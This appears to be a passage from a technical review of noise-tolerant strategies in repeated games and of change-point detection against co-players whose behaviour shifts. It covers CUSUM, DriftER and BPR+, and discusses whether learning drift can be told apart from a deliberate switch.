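Contrite tit-for-tat leaves it to the player that erred to restore cooperation. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by accepting a retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A defects by mistake in round 1, B defects in round 2 while A cooperates, and both cooperate from round 3. Each earns 5 points over the first two rounds, instead of the 6 it would have earned if both had cooperated. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found the strategy much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming such errors and just as good at invading a population of defectors.

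A strategy that answers defection with defection is vulnerable to errors of perception. If B wrongly records a defection by A, B retaliates, believing it has good reason. A knows of no offence that would justify this, so it treats the retaliation as an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Both then keep defecting while each waits for the other to make amends. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, which studies cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts of the past, describes the same pattern in people, where neither side will apologise because each believes it is owed an apology.

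A learner could use contrition to handle exploration noise, since it knows which of its own moves were random and could accept one retaliation for each. This doesn't work for learning drift, because the drifting agent chose every move as the best available and so has no record of a mistake.

A third approach limits the length of the punishment. In one version, which game theorists call T2, both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then cooperate again, whatever happened in between. Each player loses an average of 4.5 points per accident. A limit protects a learning co-player only if it is short enough. The prisoner's dilemma learner above recovers from seven rounds of punishment, but after eight it defects when its co-player returns to cooperation, earns 5, and so learns to exploit that cooperation. In the stag hunt, the limit was three rounds.

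Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition with Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift. The simplest form of Pavlov, used here, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. When two Pavlov players meet, one accidental defection leads both to defect once and then return to cooperation. The table gives the average payoff when both players follow the same rule and 1 per cent of moves go wrong, and the average payoff to a player who always defects against that rule when there are no errors.

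| Rule | What follows one accident | Average payoff | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Permanent defection | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections until another accident | 2.25 | 1 |
| T2 | Two rounds of mutual defection | 2.91 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 2.95 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = ⅓ | Two retaliations on average | 2.97 | 2.33 |
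| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2.98 | 1 |

Contrition looks best in this calculation because every error is one of execution, which the player that made it can recognise. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers fast but lets a constant defector earn as much as an honest cooperator. Forgiving rules also do well in studies of evolving populations. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable under noise and exploitation when players move in turn. However, in simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), evolved strategies lost efficiency in some games once the minimum noise level reached about 1 in 100.

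### How people behave when they know about the noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people deal with accidental defections. 384 people recruited at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, anonymously and with a new partner for each game. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. In the main sessions the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate, and the computer told them when it had reversed their own move but never when it had reversed their partner's.

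The experimenters analysed the last four games of each session, after players had had some time to learn. People cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times the cost, and in 49 to 61 per cent at the higher ratios. At the highest ratio, 4, the experimenters also ran sessions with fewer errors or none.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
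|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Still cooperated after partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were far more tolerant when a defection might have been an accident, and at the lower error rate they cooperated about as much as people who faced no errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. The experimenters estimated that when errors were possible, people commonly used lenient strategies, reacting only after two or three bad rounds, and almost nobody used win-stay, lose-shift.

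Lenient strategies earned more if cooperation was valuable enough. At the ratio of 4, the experimenters calculated that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would earn 29.7 units per game against the strategies people used. Tit-for-tat would earn 29.0, grim 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. At the ratio of 1.5, constant defection did best, with 3.7 units compared with 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats. Lenient strategies can also be exploited. With the payoffs used in this section, a player that defects every second round against tit-for-two-tats averages 4 points per round while its opponent averages 1.5, though hardly anyone in the experiment tried this.

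Even at the ratio of 4, 16 per cent of people defected in more than 85 per cent of all rounds. A partner who opened with cooperation did not make them more cooperative in the next game. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people tried cooperating so rarely that they never learned what it could earn. They are like the stag-hunt learner that plays safe and so gets no evidence that its co-player has changed. Other players did respond to how their partners opened. At the main error rate, people in general opened with cooperation 72 per cent of the time after meeting a partner who had done so, and 65 per cent after meeting one who had opened with defection.

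The main result of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* seems solid. FORRT lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and rates it successful. But the players in the experiment knew the error rate, and the errors were independent, so two accidents in a row were unlikely and a second defection was good evidence of intent. A learning agent's co-player usually doesn't know how often the agent explores, and learning drift produces long runs of defections. A rule that forgives only the first defection would punish that drift as if it were deliberate.

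### Noise near the stag hunt's threshold

In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly and colleagues look for a learning rule that would sustain cooperation without building forgiveness into the strategy. Their agents are policy-gradient learners, which raise the probability of an action when it earns more than the learner's average recent payoff (the baseline) and lower it when the action earns less.

Suppose two such learners play the stag hunt and both cooperate with probability 0.75, just above the threshold of 0.7. On average, learning raises both probabilities, but this effect is weak compared with the random variation in payoffs. A few unlucky rounds can lower one learner's probability to 0.68. The other's then tends to fall slowly too, and once it drops below 0.7, each learner's decline speeds up the other's. Ganguly and colleagues call the region above the threshold the Basin of Trust and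 the region below it the Basin of Fear.

That mechanism is sound, but the paper's formula for the collapse doesn't establish it. In the formula, the probability of cooperating decays exponentially towards 0.7 from above, so it never crosses 0.7. Random variation has to push it below that value. The paper also calls the collapse irreversible, but this is true only while the co-player also stays below the threshold. If the co-player recovers, the learner's average push turns positive again.

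The paper argues that making agents cautious about variable payoffs discourages cooperation, and this part of the theory holds up. The safe action always yields 2, while cooperating yields 5 or −5, so an agent that dislikes variable payoffs lowers its valuation only of cooperation. If it subtracts β standard deviations from the average payoff, it cooperates only when q − 0.7 is at least β√(q(1 − q)), where q is the co-player's probability of cooperating. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold for q from 0.70 to 0.87. The paper's own approximation understates this effect, giving a threshold of only 0.72, because it divides by the payoff spread of 10 once too often.

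The paper proposes that the learner update more cautiously when its co-player is hard to predict. The learner keeps a moving average p̂ of the co-player's cooperation and multiplies each update from a cooperative move by a trust factor, 1/(1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)). Updates from safe moves stay at full size. At β = 1 the factor is 1 when the co-player is fully predictable and 0.8 when it is least predictable, so the damping is mild. According to the paper, this lowers the threshold p* by βp*(1 − p*)/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs from cooperating. Two of the three thresholds the paper prints for β = 1 do not follow from that formula.

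| Game, with the paper's names | Original threshold | Printed new threshold | New threshold from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.679 |
| Chicken | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
| Pure coordination | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.259 |

In the stag hunt, the cooperative region above the threshold would therefore grow by 7 per cent. The paper gives 17 per cent, but that is how far its incorrect threshold falls.

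More basically, the threshold may not move at all, because the trust factor τ shrinks an update without changing its sign. The paper's proof starts from the condition b + τ(Q − b) ≥ 2, where Q is the average payoff from cooperating and b is the baseline. If b is 2, this reduces to Q ≥ 2, and the threshold stays at 0.7 whatever τ is. If b is above 2, the threshold falls, because a learner used to high payoffs is disappointed by both actions and the trust factor shrinks only its disappointment with cooperating. A baseline of 3 gives the paper's formula, and a baseline of 5 would lower the threshold to about 0.63. If b is below 2, the threshold rises.

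But the baseline is the learner's own average payoff. At the threshold both actions earn 2 on average, so an up-to-date baseline is also 2 and the gain disappears. More generally, if the learner cooperates with probability p and its baseline is exact, the average push towards cooperation is proportional to (Q − 2)(τ(1 − p) + p). The second bracket is always positive, so the push changes sign at Q = 2, just as it did without the trust factor. The trust factor still has a temporary effect when the baseline lags. After a good spell the baseline stays above 2 for a while, which keeps the cooperative region larger, and after a bad spell it stays below 2, which makes recovery harder. Smaller updates also make a few unlucky rounds less likely to carry the learner across the threshold, though a lower learning rate would do that too.

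The experiments don't settle the matter. In the main runs, a learner with β = 1 kept cooperating, one with β = −1 gave up, and a standard policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, cooperated about 63 per cent of the time. Their partner didn't learn, because the experimenters drew its strategy at random at every step. If the draws favoured neither action, it cooperated half the time on average. With the stag hunt payoffs above, cooperating with such a partner earns an average of 0 per round, and playing safe earns 2. In that case, the β = 1 learner's high cooperation rate was a failure to learn, because it had stopped responding to its partner.

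The labels for β also conflict. In the theory a positive β means aversion to risk, but in the main runs β = 1 is labelled "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". The labels are reversed again in a second set of runs, where learners with β of 1 and 2 did worst, falling to about 50 per cent cooperation when partner noise was 40 per cent. The two results may be compatible if caution was applied to updates in the main runs and to payoffs in the second set, as one caption suggests. But the ordinary risk-neutral learner in the second set stayed above 90 per cent cooperation at the same noise level, although the paper's theory predicts that noise makes such learners collapse.

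## How quickly can a change in another agent's behaviour be detected without false alarms?

A player that forgives some defections still has to decide how many bad rounds are enough evidence that its co-player has changed. Statisticians call this change-point detection. Observations arrive one at a time, and the process that produces them may change at some unknown moment. A good detector has a short detection delay (the time between the change and the alarm) and rarely raises false alarms. Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

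### Adding up the evidence

The standard procedure is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It compares two descriptions of the co-player, one for before the change and one for after. Suppose a co-player has been cooperating in 95 per cent of rounds, and the worry is that it will drop to 70 per cent. A defection is six times as likely at the new rate (0.30/0.05), and a cooperative move is 0.74 times as likely (0.70/0.95). CUSUM takes the logarithm of each ratio, which is +1.79 for a defection and −0.31 for a cooperative move, and adds it to a running score. If the score falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, CUSUM raises the alarm. As a formula,

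new score = max(0, old score + log(probability at the new rate / probability at the old rate)).

Without the reset, a long good record would delay the detection of a change. At a 95 per cent cooperation rate the score loses about 0.2 per round, so after a hundred rounds it would be near −20. If cooperation then fell to 70 per cent, the score would take about 60 rounds just to climb back to zero. Fictitious play has the same problem with long histories.

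Rescaled for readability, the score falls by 1 point after a cooperative move and rises by almost 6 after a defection, and the alarm is raised at 16. Six cooperative rounds cancel out a single defection, but three defections in five rounds can trigger the alarm by taking the score through 6, 5, 11, 10 and 16. If the co-player stops cooperating altogether, this CUSUM responds after three rounds, compared with 36 for the fictitious player in the second section.

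### The fastest possible alarm

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any detector can be if its false alarms are rare. He fixed the average time between false alarms and looked at the worst case, in which the change comes just after the least helpful run of observations. (For CUSUM, that means the score is at zero when the change happens.) As false alarms become rarer, the shortest achievable average delay in this worst case approaches

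log(average rounds between false alarms) / Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different the new behaviour is from the old. It is the average amount that one round of the new behaviour adds to the sum of log ratios, before any resets. In the example it is 0.7 × (−0.31) + 0.3 × 1.79, or about 0.32. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this limit. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no detector beats CUSUM in Lorden's worst case, even when false alarms are not especially rare.

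If the player accepts one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, the logarithm is 6.9 and the formula gives a delay of about 21 rounds. The formula is an asymptotic approximation, accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The last column of the table gives CUSUM's actual average delay, calculated by following every path the score can take, with scores rounded to whole points.

| Cooperation falls from 95% to | Average rounds between false alarms | Delay from Lorden's formula | CUSUM's delay, calculated directly |
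|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 | 21 | 14 |
| 70% | 100,000 | 36 | 28 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 335 | 101 |

The formula overstates the delay in all three cases, by a factor of more than three for the small change. But it is right about how the delay scales, which matters most. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about 14 rounds to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A smaller change takes much longer to detect, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the size of the change. If the two delivery firms deal with each other once a day, a drop from 95 to 90 per cent takes more than three months to detect, even with a detector designed for exactly that change.

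### Why a learner is harder to catch

CUSUM assumes that the player knows the old rate and the new rate, and that the co-player jumps from one to the other. Some learners change almost that abruptly. The small learner in the first section jumped from rare defections to almost constant defection after its seventh experiment, and a detector would need only about three rounds to pick up the change. Changes in a policy-gradient learner are harder to detect because it adjusts its probabilities a little at a time.

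Suppose a co-player's cooperation rate starts at 95 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. A natural test is to compare the last 50 rounds with the 50 before them. The average rates in the two windows differ by 5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its random variation). The standard error is about 6 points early in the decline and 8 points by the time the rate is near 80 per cent. An observer that raised the alarm whenever cooperation dropped by one standard error would get a false alarm in about one comparison in six.

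Longer windows help but take more time to fill. Each window needs about 140 rounds for the expected difference to reach three standard errors. By the end of the second window, cooperation has already fallen to 67 per cent, below the stag hunt's threshold of 70 per cent.

The CUSUM above compares recent play with a fixed record of how the co-player used to behave, so it eventually detects the drift. However, its score doesn't start to rise on average until cooperation falls below about 85 per cent, nearly 100 rounds into the decline. A detector that keeps updating its record may never detect the drift, because the co-player always behaves much as it did a short time before.

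When the new rate is unknown, a detector can test many possible rates and starting times and use the best fit, which is called the generalized likelihood ratio method. Testing more possibilities makes a good fit by chance more likely, so the threshold for declaring a change must be higher. In *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, DiGiovanni and Tewari considered this method for detecting a change of strategy, but chose a simpler test because they lacked the mathematical results to prove how often the generalized likelihood ratio method would err.

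An agent can also handle gradual change by continuously estimating its co-player's behaviour instead of raising an alarm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, did this for games in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves, such as sharing out fruit on a grid. They trained a neural network on the movements of cooperative and selfish agents to estimate how cooperative a new co-player was from its recent moves. Their agent then played slightly more cooperatively than the estimate. This method needs no alarm threshold, but the estimate lags behind a changing co-player because it depends on a stretch of past play.

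### AWESOME: two hypotheses and a restart

In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm built a learning algorithm around a test for change. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The algorithm is given the payoffs and computes an equilibrium of the one-round game before play starts. It then plays in epochs, blocks of rounds that get longer over time.

AWESOME starts with the hypothesis that everyone is playing the computed equilibrium, and it plays its own part of that equilibrium. At the end of each epoch, it compares how often each player used each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If any frequency differs by more than a threshold, it rejects the hypothesis, picks one of its actions at random and plays it every round.

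From then on, AWESOME relies on a weaker hypothesis, that every player is following some stationary strategy. It tests this by comparing the action frequencies in each epoch with those in the previous one. It skips the test once to allow for its own change of action. If the hypothesis passes the test, AWESOME changes its action only when another would have earned clearly more against the last epoch's play. If it fails, AWESOME discards everything it has learned and restarts from the equilibrium.

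With fixed thresholds and epoch lengths, AWESOME would keep restarting forever against a co-player with a constant random strategy, because unusual epochs would keep occurring by chance. It would also never detect a change smaller than the threshold. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore shrink the thresholds while lengthening the epochs. The chance that a frequency measured over N rounds is off by x or more is at most 1/(4Nx²), so halving the threshold requires epochs at least four times as long to keep this limit from rising. The epochs must grow even faster to keep the total chance of a false alarm, across infinitely many epochs, below one.

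This makes the epochs very long. For two players with two actions each, and thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.067, the schedule in the proof gives epochs of 200, about 2,500 and about 12,000 rounds. AWESOME tests only at the end of an epoch, so a co-player that changes early in the third epoch could go unnoticed for thousands of rounds. Conitzer and Sandholm give proofs but no experiments, and leave open which schedules would be faster.

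AWESOME also tests its own actions. If the equilibrium requires it to randomise, its draws may by chance look inconsistent with the equilibrium, and it then rejects the equilibrium hypothesis even though it is following the equilibrium exactly. When it moves to a better action late in the process, its own play looks non-stationary, so it restarts. Testing its own actions keeps it in step with other AWESOME players, which see the same record and react in the same way. Few learning algorithms account for how their own changes look to a co-player.

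Conitzer and Sandholm prove that AWESOME converges to a best response if the other players eventually become stationary, and to an equilibrium against other AWESOME players. Neither result covers a co-player that keeps learning by some other method. The algorithm also isn't designed to preserve cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium it returns to is mutual defection. In the stag hunt, it might start from the equilibrium in which both cooperate, but if its co-player explores by playing safe in a tenth of rounds, AWESOME will reject that equilibrium once its threshold is well below 0.1. It then picks an action at random, so half the time it plays safe for at least one full epoch.

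### Detectors for co-players that switch

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes co-players that adapt smoothly from those that change abruptly. Most detectors from the following years were designed for abrupt change and assume that the co-player follows one stationary strategy for a while, then jumps to another.

One way to detect a sudden change is to learn the co-player's strategy twice and compare the results. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues describe MDP-CL, which first explores to learn how the co-player responds in each situation, then plays the best response. It also learns a second model from newer rounds and compares the two models every w rounds. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards the old model and starts learning again.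 Its designers tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The later work argues that the right threshold and w depend heavily on the game and the co-player, and that the best value of w is known only after the game is over.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's method (2021) also compares one period with the next. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, so it draws a guess about the co-player's strategy at random, in proportion to each guess's probability, and acts as if that guess were true. After each epoch, it compares how often the co-player chose each action in each situation with the frequencies from the previous epoch. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the agent discards what it has learned.

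DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with a suitable threshold, the losses from not knowing the co-player's strategies in advance grow at close to the slowest possible rate. The proof assumes that the co-player switches strategy rarely, that each switch is large, and that at least two epochs of stationary play follow it. A switch near the end of an epoch barely affects that epoch's frequencies, so the agent may need the next epoch to detect it.

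In their experiments, the co-player switched five times in 100,000 rounds, and each epoch lasted at least 2,500 rounds. The method did better than agents that never reset or that reset on a fixed schedule, in the prisoner's dilemma, two other repeated games and a grid game. But the threshold was so high that, in a game with two actions, behaviour in at least one situation had to shift by more than 75 percentage points to set off the alarm. A fall in cooperation from 95 to 70 per cent would usually go unnoticed. A situation that came up only once or twice per epoch could also trigger the alarm by chance.

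DiGiovanni and Tewari defend the assumption that switches are rare with the example of an advanced opponent that knows enough about the agent to have little need to explore or learn. This is a reasonable model of a skilled manipulator, but it doesn't cover a co-player that is still learning.

#### Watching for wrong predictions

A detector can react faster if it checks its predictions after every round. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, a method that learns a model of the co-player, predicts its next move and records whether the prediction was right. DriftER then calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate. If the upper end of the interval rises for n rounds in a row, DriftER registers a switch and learns a new model. The method assumes that the co-player doesn't switch while DriftER is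 learning, and that the co-player explores or makes mistakes with at most a small probability ε in each round.

DriftER in effect waits for n wrong predictions in a row, because the upper end of the interval normally rises after a wrong prediction and falls after a right one. Exploration alone produces such a run with probability at most ε^n, so a small n can be enough. With ε at 5 per cent and n at 3, a false alarm comes about once in 8,400 rounds. But if cooperation falls from 95 to 70 per cent, three defections in a row take an average of 51 rounds to appear. A CUSUM with nearly the same false-alarm rate needs about 20 rounds. DriftER is slower because a single cooperative move resets its count, while in CUSUM that move subtracts only a sixth of what a defection adds. An early version of DriftER was more flexible, since it required the upper end to rise in only m of the last n rounds.

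Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested DriftER in repeated games and in Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which brokers compete to buy and sell electricity. In the early market tests, the rival broker bid with one fixed price limit, then switched to a higher one halfway through. DriftER detected the change faster than MDP-CL and made more profit.

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a running-error detector that is closer to CUSUM. It starts with a bank of policies that the co-player might follow and a trained response to each. If a policy gives the observed action probability p, that policy's error for the round is 1 − p. The detector adds this error to the policy's running total and subtracts an allowance for normal randomness, but the total cannot fall below zero. When the total for the assumed policy reaches a threshold,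 the detector switches to the policy with the smallest total.

A parameter called strictness sets the allowance, with the same compromise between delay and false alarms. If the assumed policy cooperates 95 per cent of the time and strictness is 0.9, a cooperative move lowers the running total by 0.09 and a defection raises it by 0.81. If cooperation drops to 70 per cent, the total grows by 0.18 per round on average, so the detector soon responds. If cooperation drops to 90 per cent, the total grows by less than 0.005 per round and the change is almost undetectable. At a strictness of 0.99, the detector responds to smaller changes, but the total barely falls even when the co-player follows the assumed policy, so false alarms become common.

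Mridul and colleagues tested the method in a game where two predators must each catch one of two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to detect the switch and pursue the remaining prey. The agent with the detector averaged 90 points per episode, compared with 60 for an agent trained with PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm. The comparison favours the agent with the detector because it had access to both policies its partner could use, while the PPO agent had no model of its partner.

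#### Watching the rewards

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes BPR+, an algorithm that monitors its own rewards to track which strategy an opponent is using. It stores a library of known strategies, along with the rewards that each of its responses tends to earn against each strategy. After every round, it updates the probability of each strategy by Bayes' rule. It keeps every probability above zero so that it can return to a strategy that had seemed unlikely. If the recent rewards are unlikely under every known strategy, BPR+ learns a new model and adds it to the library.

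In the main test, an opponent changed from tit-for-tat to constant defection halfway through a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. BPR+ detected the change within three rounds, while a version of MDP-CL that also knew the possible strategies needed more than 30. BPR+ could be this fast because it knew both strategies and neither was random. A tit-for-tat player never defects against a steady cooperator, so a single defection is close to conclusive evidence of a change. When the opponent switched to a strategy missing from the library, BPR+ took about 60 rounds to detect and learn it, but only about three to detect it when it came back later.

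Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, gave their agent an estimate of how often opponents change. As the expected time of a change approaches, the agent's beliefs move back towards their starting values, so it needs less evidence to conclude that the opponent has changed. In their small grid game, opponents changed every ten games and the agent knew this, but a co-player that is learning rarely changes at such regular, known intervals.

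All these methods assume that the co-player switches strategy for reasons of its own. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents Bayes-ToMoP ("ToM" stands for theory of mind), which allows for a co-player that is also trying to identify the agent's strategy. It predicts what such an opponent would do and uses its own recent win rate to set how much weight to give the prediction. When its win rate falls below a threshold against every strategy it knows, it starts learning a new response. Using a longer record of results makes detection more accurate but slower.

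In a simulated soccer game, Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8 per cent of the time against an opponent that reasoned in the way BPR+ does, while BPR+ won about half the time. Against an opponent that switched between fixed strategies, Bayes-ToMoP won 98.2 per cent of the time and BPR+ 99.4 per cent, because Bayes-ToMoP first had to rule out the more sophisticated kind of opponent. The method suits contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When both agents can do well by cooperating, an agent can infer little from its win rate about what its co-player is doing.

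### Changes that stay hidden

Some changes produce no evidence unless the observer acts differently. Suppose an agent has learned that its co-player always defects, so the agent always defects too. If the co-player switches to tit-for-tat, it copies the agent's defections and looks the same as before. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents*, call this shadowing. No statistical test can help, because the old and new strategies give each move the same probability while the agent keeps defecting. The divergence in Lorden's formula is therefore zero, and the delay is infinite.

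The remedy is to keep exploring after finding a good response. In the BPR+ experiments, when an opponent switched from constant defection to tit-for-tat, an agent that kept exploring averaged 1.67 points per round, compared with 0.99 for one that did not and 2.0 for one told about the switch. Against the other kinds of switch, exploring lowered the average by at most 0.05 points per round. R-max#, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues propose in the work on shadowing, directs its exploration better by returning to choices it has not tried for a set number of rounds.

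An agent that has been defecting can test its co-player by cooperating once or twice, which is unlikely to provoke the co-player, but an agent that has been cooperating has to defect. Until it does, it can't tell whether its co-player would retaliate or keep cooperating regardless. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that exploratory actions can themselves cause an opponent to switch strategies. The agent may then detect a change that its own test caused, while its co-player records an unprovoked defection.

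### Newer detectors and the question they leave open

Most of these algorithms are now of historical interest. Researchers tested them on small games, mostly against hand-written strategies, and the fastest needed a list of those strategies in advance. Newer methods are designed to need less prior knowledge. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a change detector to any algorithm for stationary bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown but fixed average rewards. The method doesn't need to know in advance how the rewards will change, and it did better than earlier methods in experiments. An agent could use it against a co-player by treating the co-player's behaviour as part of what determines each option's reward. But the rewards in a bandit problem don't normally react to the agent's choices, whereas a co-player may change its behaviour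 in response to what the agent does after an alarm.

Better detectors can shorten the delay, but an alarm still shows only that behaviour has changed, not why. CUSUM's score depends only on the moves. Suppose one delivery firm's agent starts holding back its trucks on 30 per cent of days because its learning algorithm has drifted, and another does so because it has worked out how much its partner will tolerate. If their moves are identical, CUSUM gives both the same score and raises an alarm on the same day. DriftER waits for several errors in a row, which filters out most exploration noise because random experiments rarely come in long runs, but it does not distinguish learning drift from a deliberate switch.

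## Can learning drift, exploration noise and a deliberate switch be told apart?

An observer that knows a co-player's behaviour has changed can look for the cause by comparing how well each possible cause predicts the moves. Suppose a co-player has cooperated for a long time, but in any round it may defect as an experiment, with probability 0.05, or switch permanently to defection, with probability 0.01. After one defection, exploration is five times as likely as a switch. If the co-player is only exploring, the probability of two defections in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If it switched at the first defection, the second was certain to follow, so the probability stays at 0.01. The odds after two defections are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of a switch, and after a third they are 80 to 1. These odds leave out the small chance of an experiment followed by a switch. A single cooperative move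 would rule out the permanent switch.

### When two causes predict the same moves

A third possibility is the small learner from the first section, whose estimates rose gradually until it suddenly preferred to defect. We assume that its chance of reaching this point in any given round is also 0.01, and that it defects in every round afterwards.

| Defections in a row | Exploration noise | Deliberate switch | Learning drift |
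|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

An observer that considered only exploration and a switch would be 99 per cent sure of a switch after three defections. If it also considered drift, it should be only about 50 per cent sure. More defections won't help it tell drift from a switch, because either one would produce them all. If the observer had initially thought drift three times as likely as a switch, it should still think so after a thousand rounds of defection.

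A learner that adjusts its probabilities a little at a time is unlikely to begin with an unbroken run of defections. If its chance of defecting rises through 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it defects three times in a row with probability only 0.006, so such a run would point strongly to a sudden switch. But a deliberate switch can also be gradual or partial. One delivery firm could decide to hold back its trucks on 10, then 20, then 30 per cent of days to find out how much the other will tolerate. Its moves would have exactly the same probabilities as the learner's. An agent can deliberately copy any path of probabilities that a learning algorithm produces, and in that case no amount of data on its moves can distinguish the two causes. Statisticians say that the causes are not identifiable from the data.

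*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, points out that Bayesian probabilities rank the models on a list but cannot show that any of them is correct. The 99 per cent figure in the example was calculated correctly, but from a list that lacked one of the possible causes.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a way to test a single model of an agent without comparing it to other models. The algorithm uses the model to generate artificial sequences of moves, scores how well each one fits the model, and scores the agent's real moves in the same way. It rejects the model if the real score would be very unusual for an artificial sequence. An observer could use this test to find that neither exploration nor a switch explains the agent's moves, but the test would not identify drift as the explanation.

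### Evidence about the cause

Persistent defection is the easiest evidence to collect, and it mainly helps distinguish exploration noise from learning drift and a deliberate switch. It can mislead an observer that retaliates, because some of the later defections may be responses to the observer's own defections. A co-player can also deliberately avoid persistent defection by defecting once and then cooperating for a while. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting in one round out of ten against a partner that never retaliates raises the defector's average payoff by 0.2 points per round and lowers its partner's by 0.3.

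The speed of a change doesn't reliably distinguish learning drift from a deliberate switch. Drift tends to be gradual, but the small learner's behaviour changed abruptly when one of its estimates rose above the other, and a patient exploiter can change its behaviour in small steps.

Gradual change is also hard to distinguish from sudden change. Suppose a co-player's cooperation rate falls steadily from 95 to 70 per cent over 50 rounds. The closest sudden alternative is a single drop from 95 to 70 per cent after about 19 rounds. Even an observer that knows both patterns exactly will typically find the 50 moves only about three times as likely under the gradual fall as under the sudden one. Wang and colleagues found that their estimator of a partner's cooperativeness became less accurate when the partner changed policy quickly.

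Another clue is whether the change depends on what the observer did. A learner that explores at random will do so whatever the observer does. Drift does depend on the observer's moves, because they determine the payoffs the learner learns from. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) relates this kind of change to "active" non-stationarity, in which the agent's own past decisions alter its environment. A strategic co-player also responds to the observer, so dependence helps to rule out exploration but does little to distinguish drift from a deliberate switch.

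An observer that always acts in the same way can't measure how a co-player's behaviour depends on the observer's actions. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's experiments, the algorithm was nearly always right about co-players that ignored the observer's actions, provided it scored the moves suitably. It often failed to reject a wrong model when co-players adapted to the observer. Some of these co-players used decision trees that branched according to the observer's past moves, so the observer never saw the branches that its usual moves didn't trigger. Accuracy rose considerably when the observer chose its moves at random, especially for the decision trees. It stayed fairly low for co-players that used neural networks, partly because two different networks could give almost identical probabilities.

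A switch that matches a known learning rule is more specific evidence of drift. If the observer knew the small learner's starting estimates and its step size of one tenth, it could predict that the learner would turn to defection straight after its seventh experiment. An agent that chose its moment independently would have only a 0.01 chance of switching in any given round, so a correct prediction would favour drift by about 100 to 1.

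This evidence is much weaker if the observer has to guess the step size. With a step of one fifth, the learner would start defecting after four experiments, and with a step of one twentieth, after fourteen. Some step size fits almost any date, so an observer who doesn't fix it in advance can explain almost any defection as learning. A co-player that knows the observer's theory can also wait until the predicted date and then defect on purpose.

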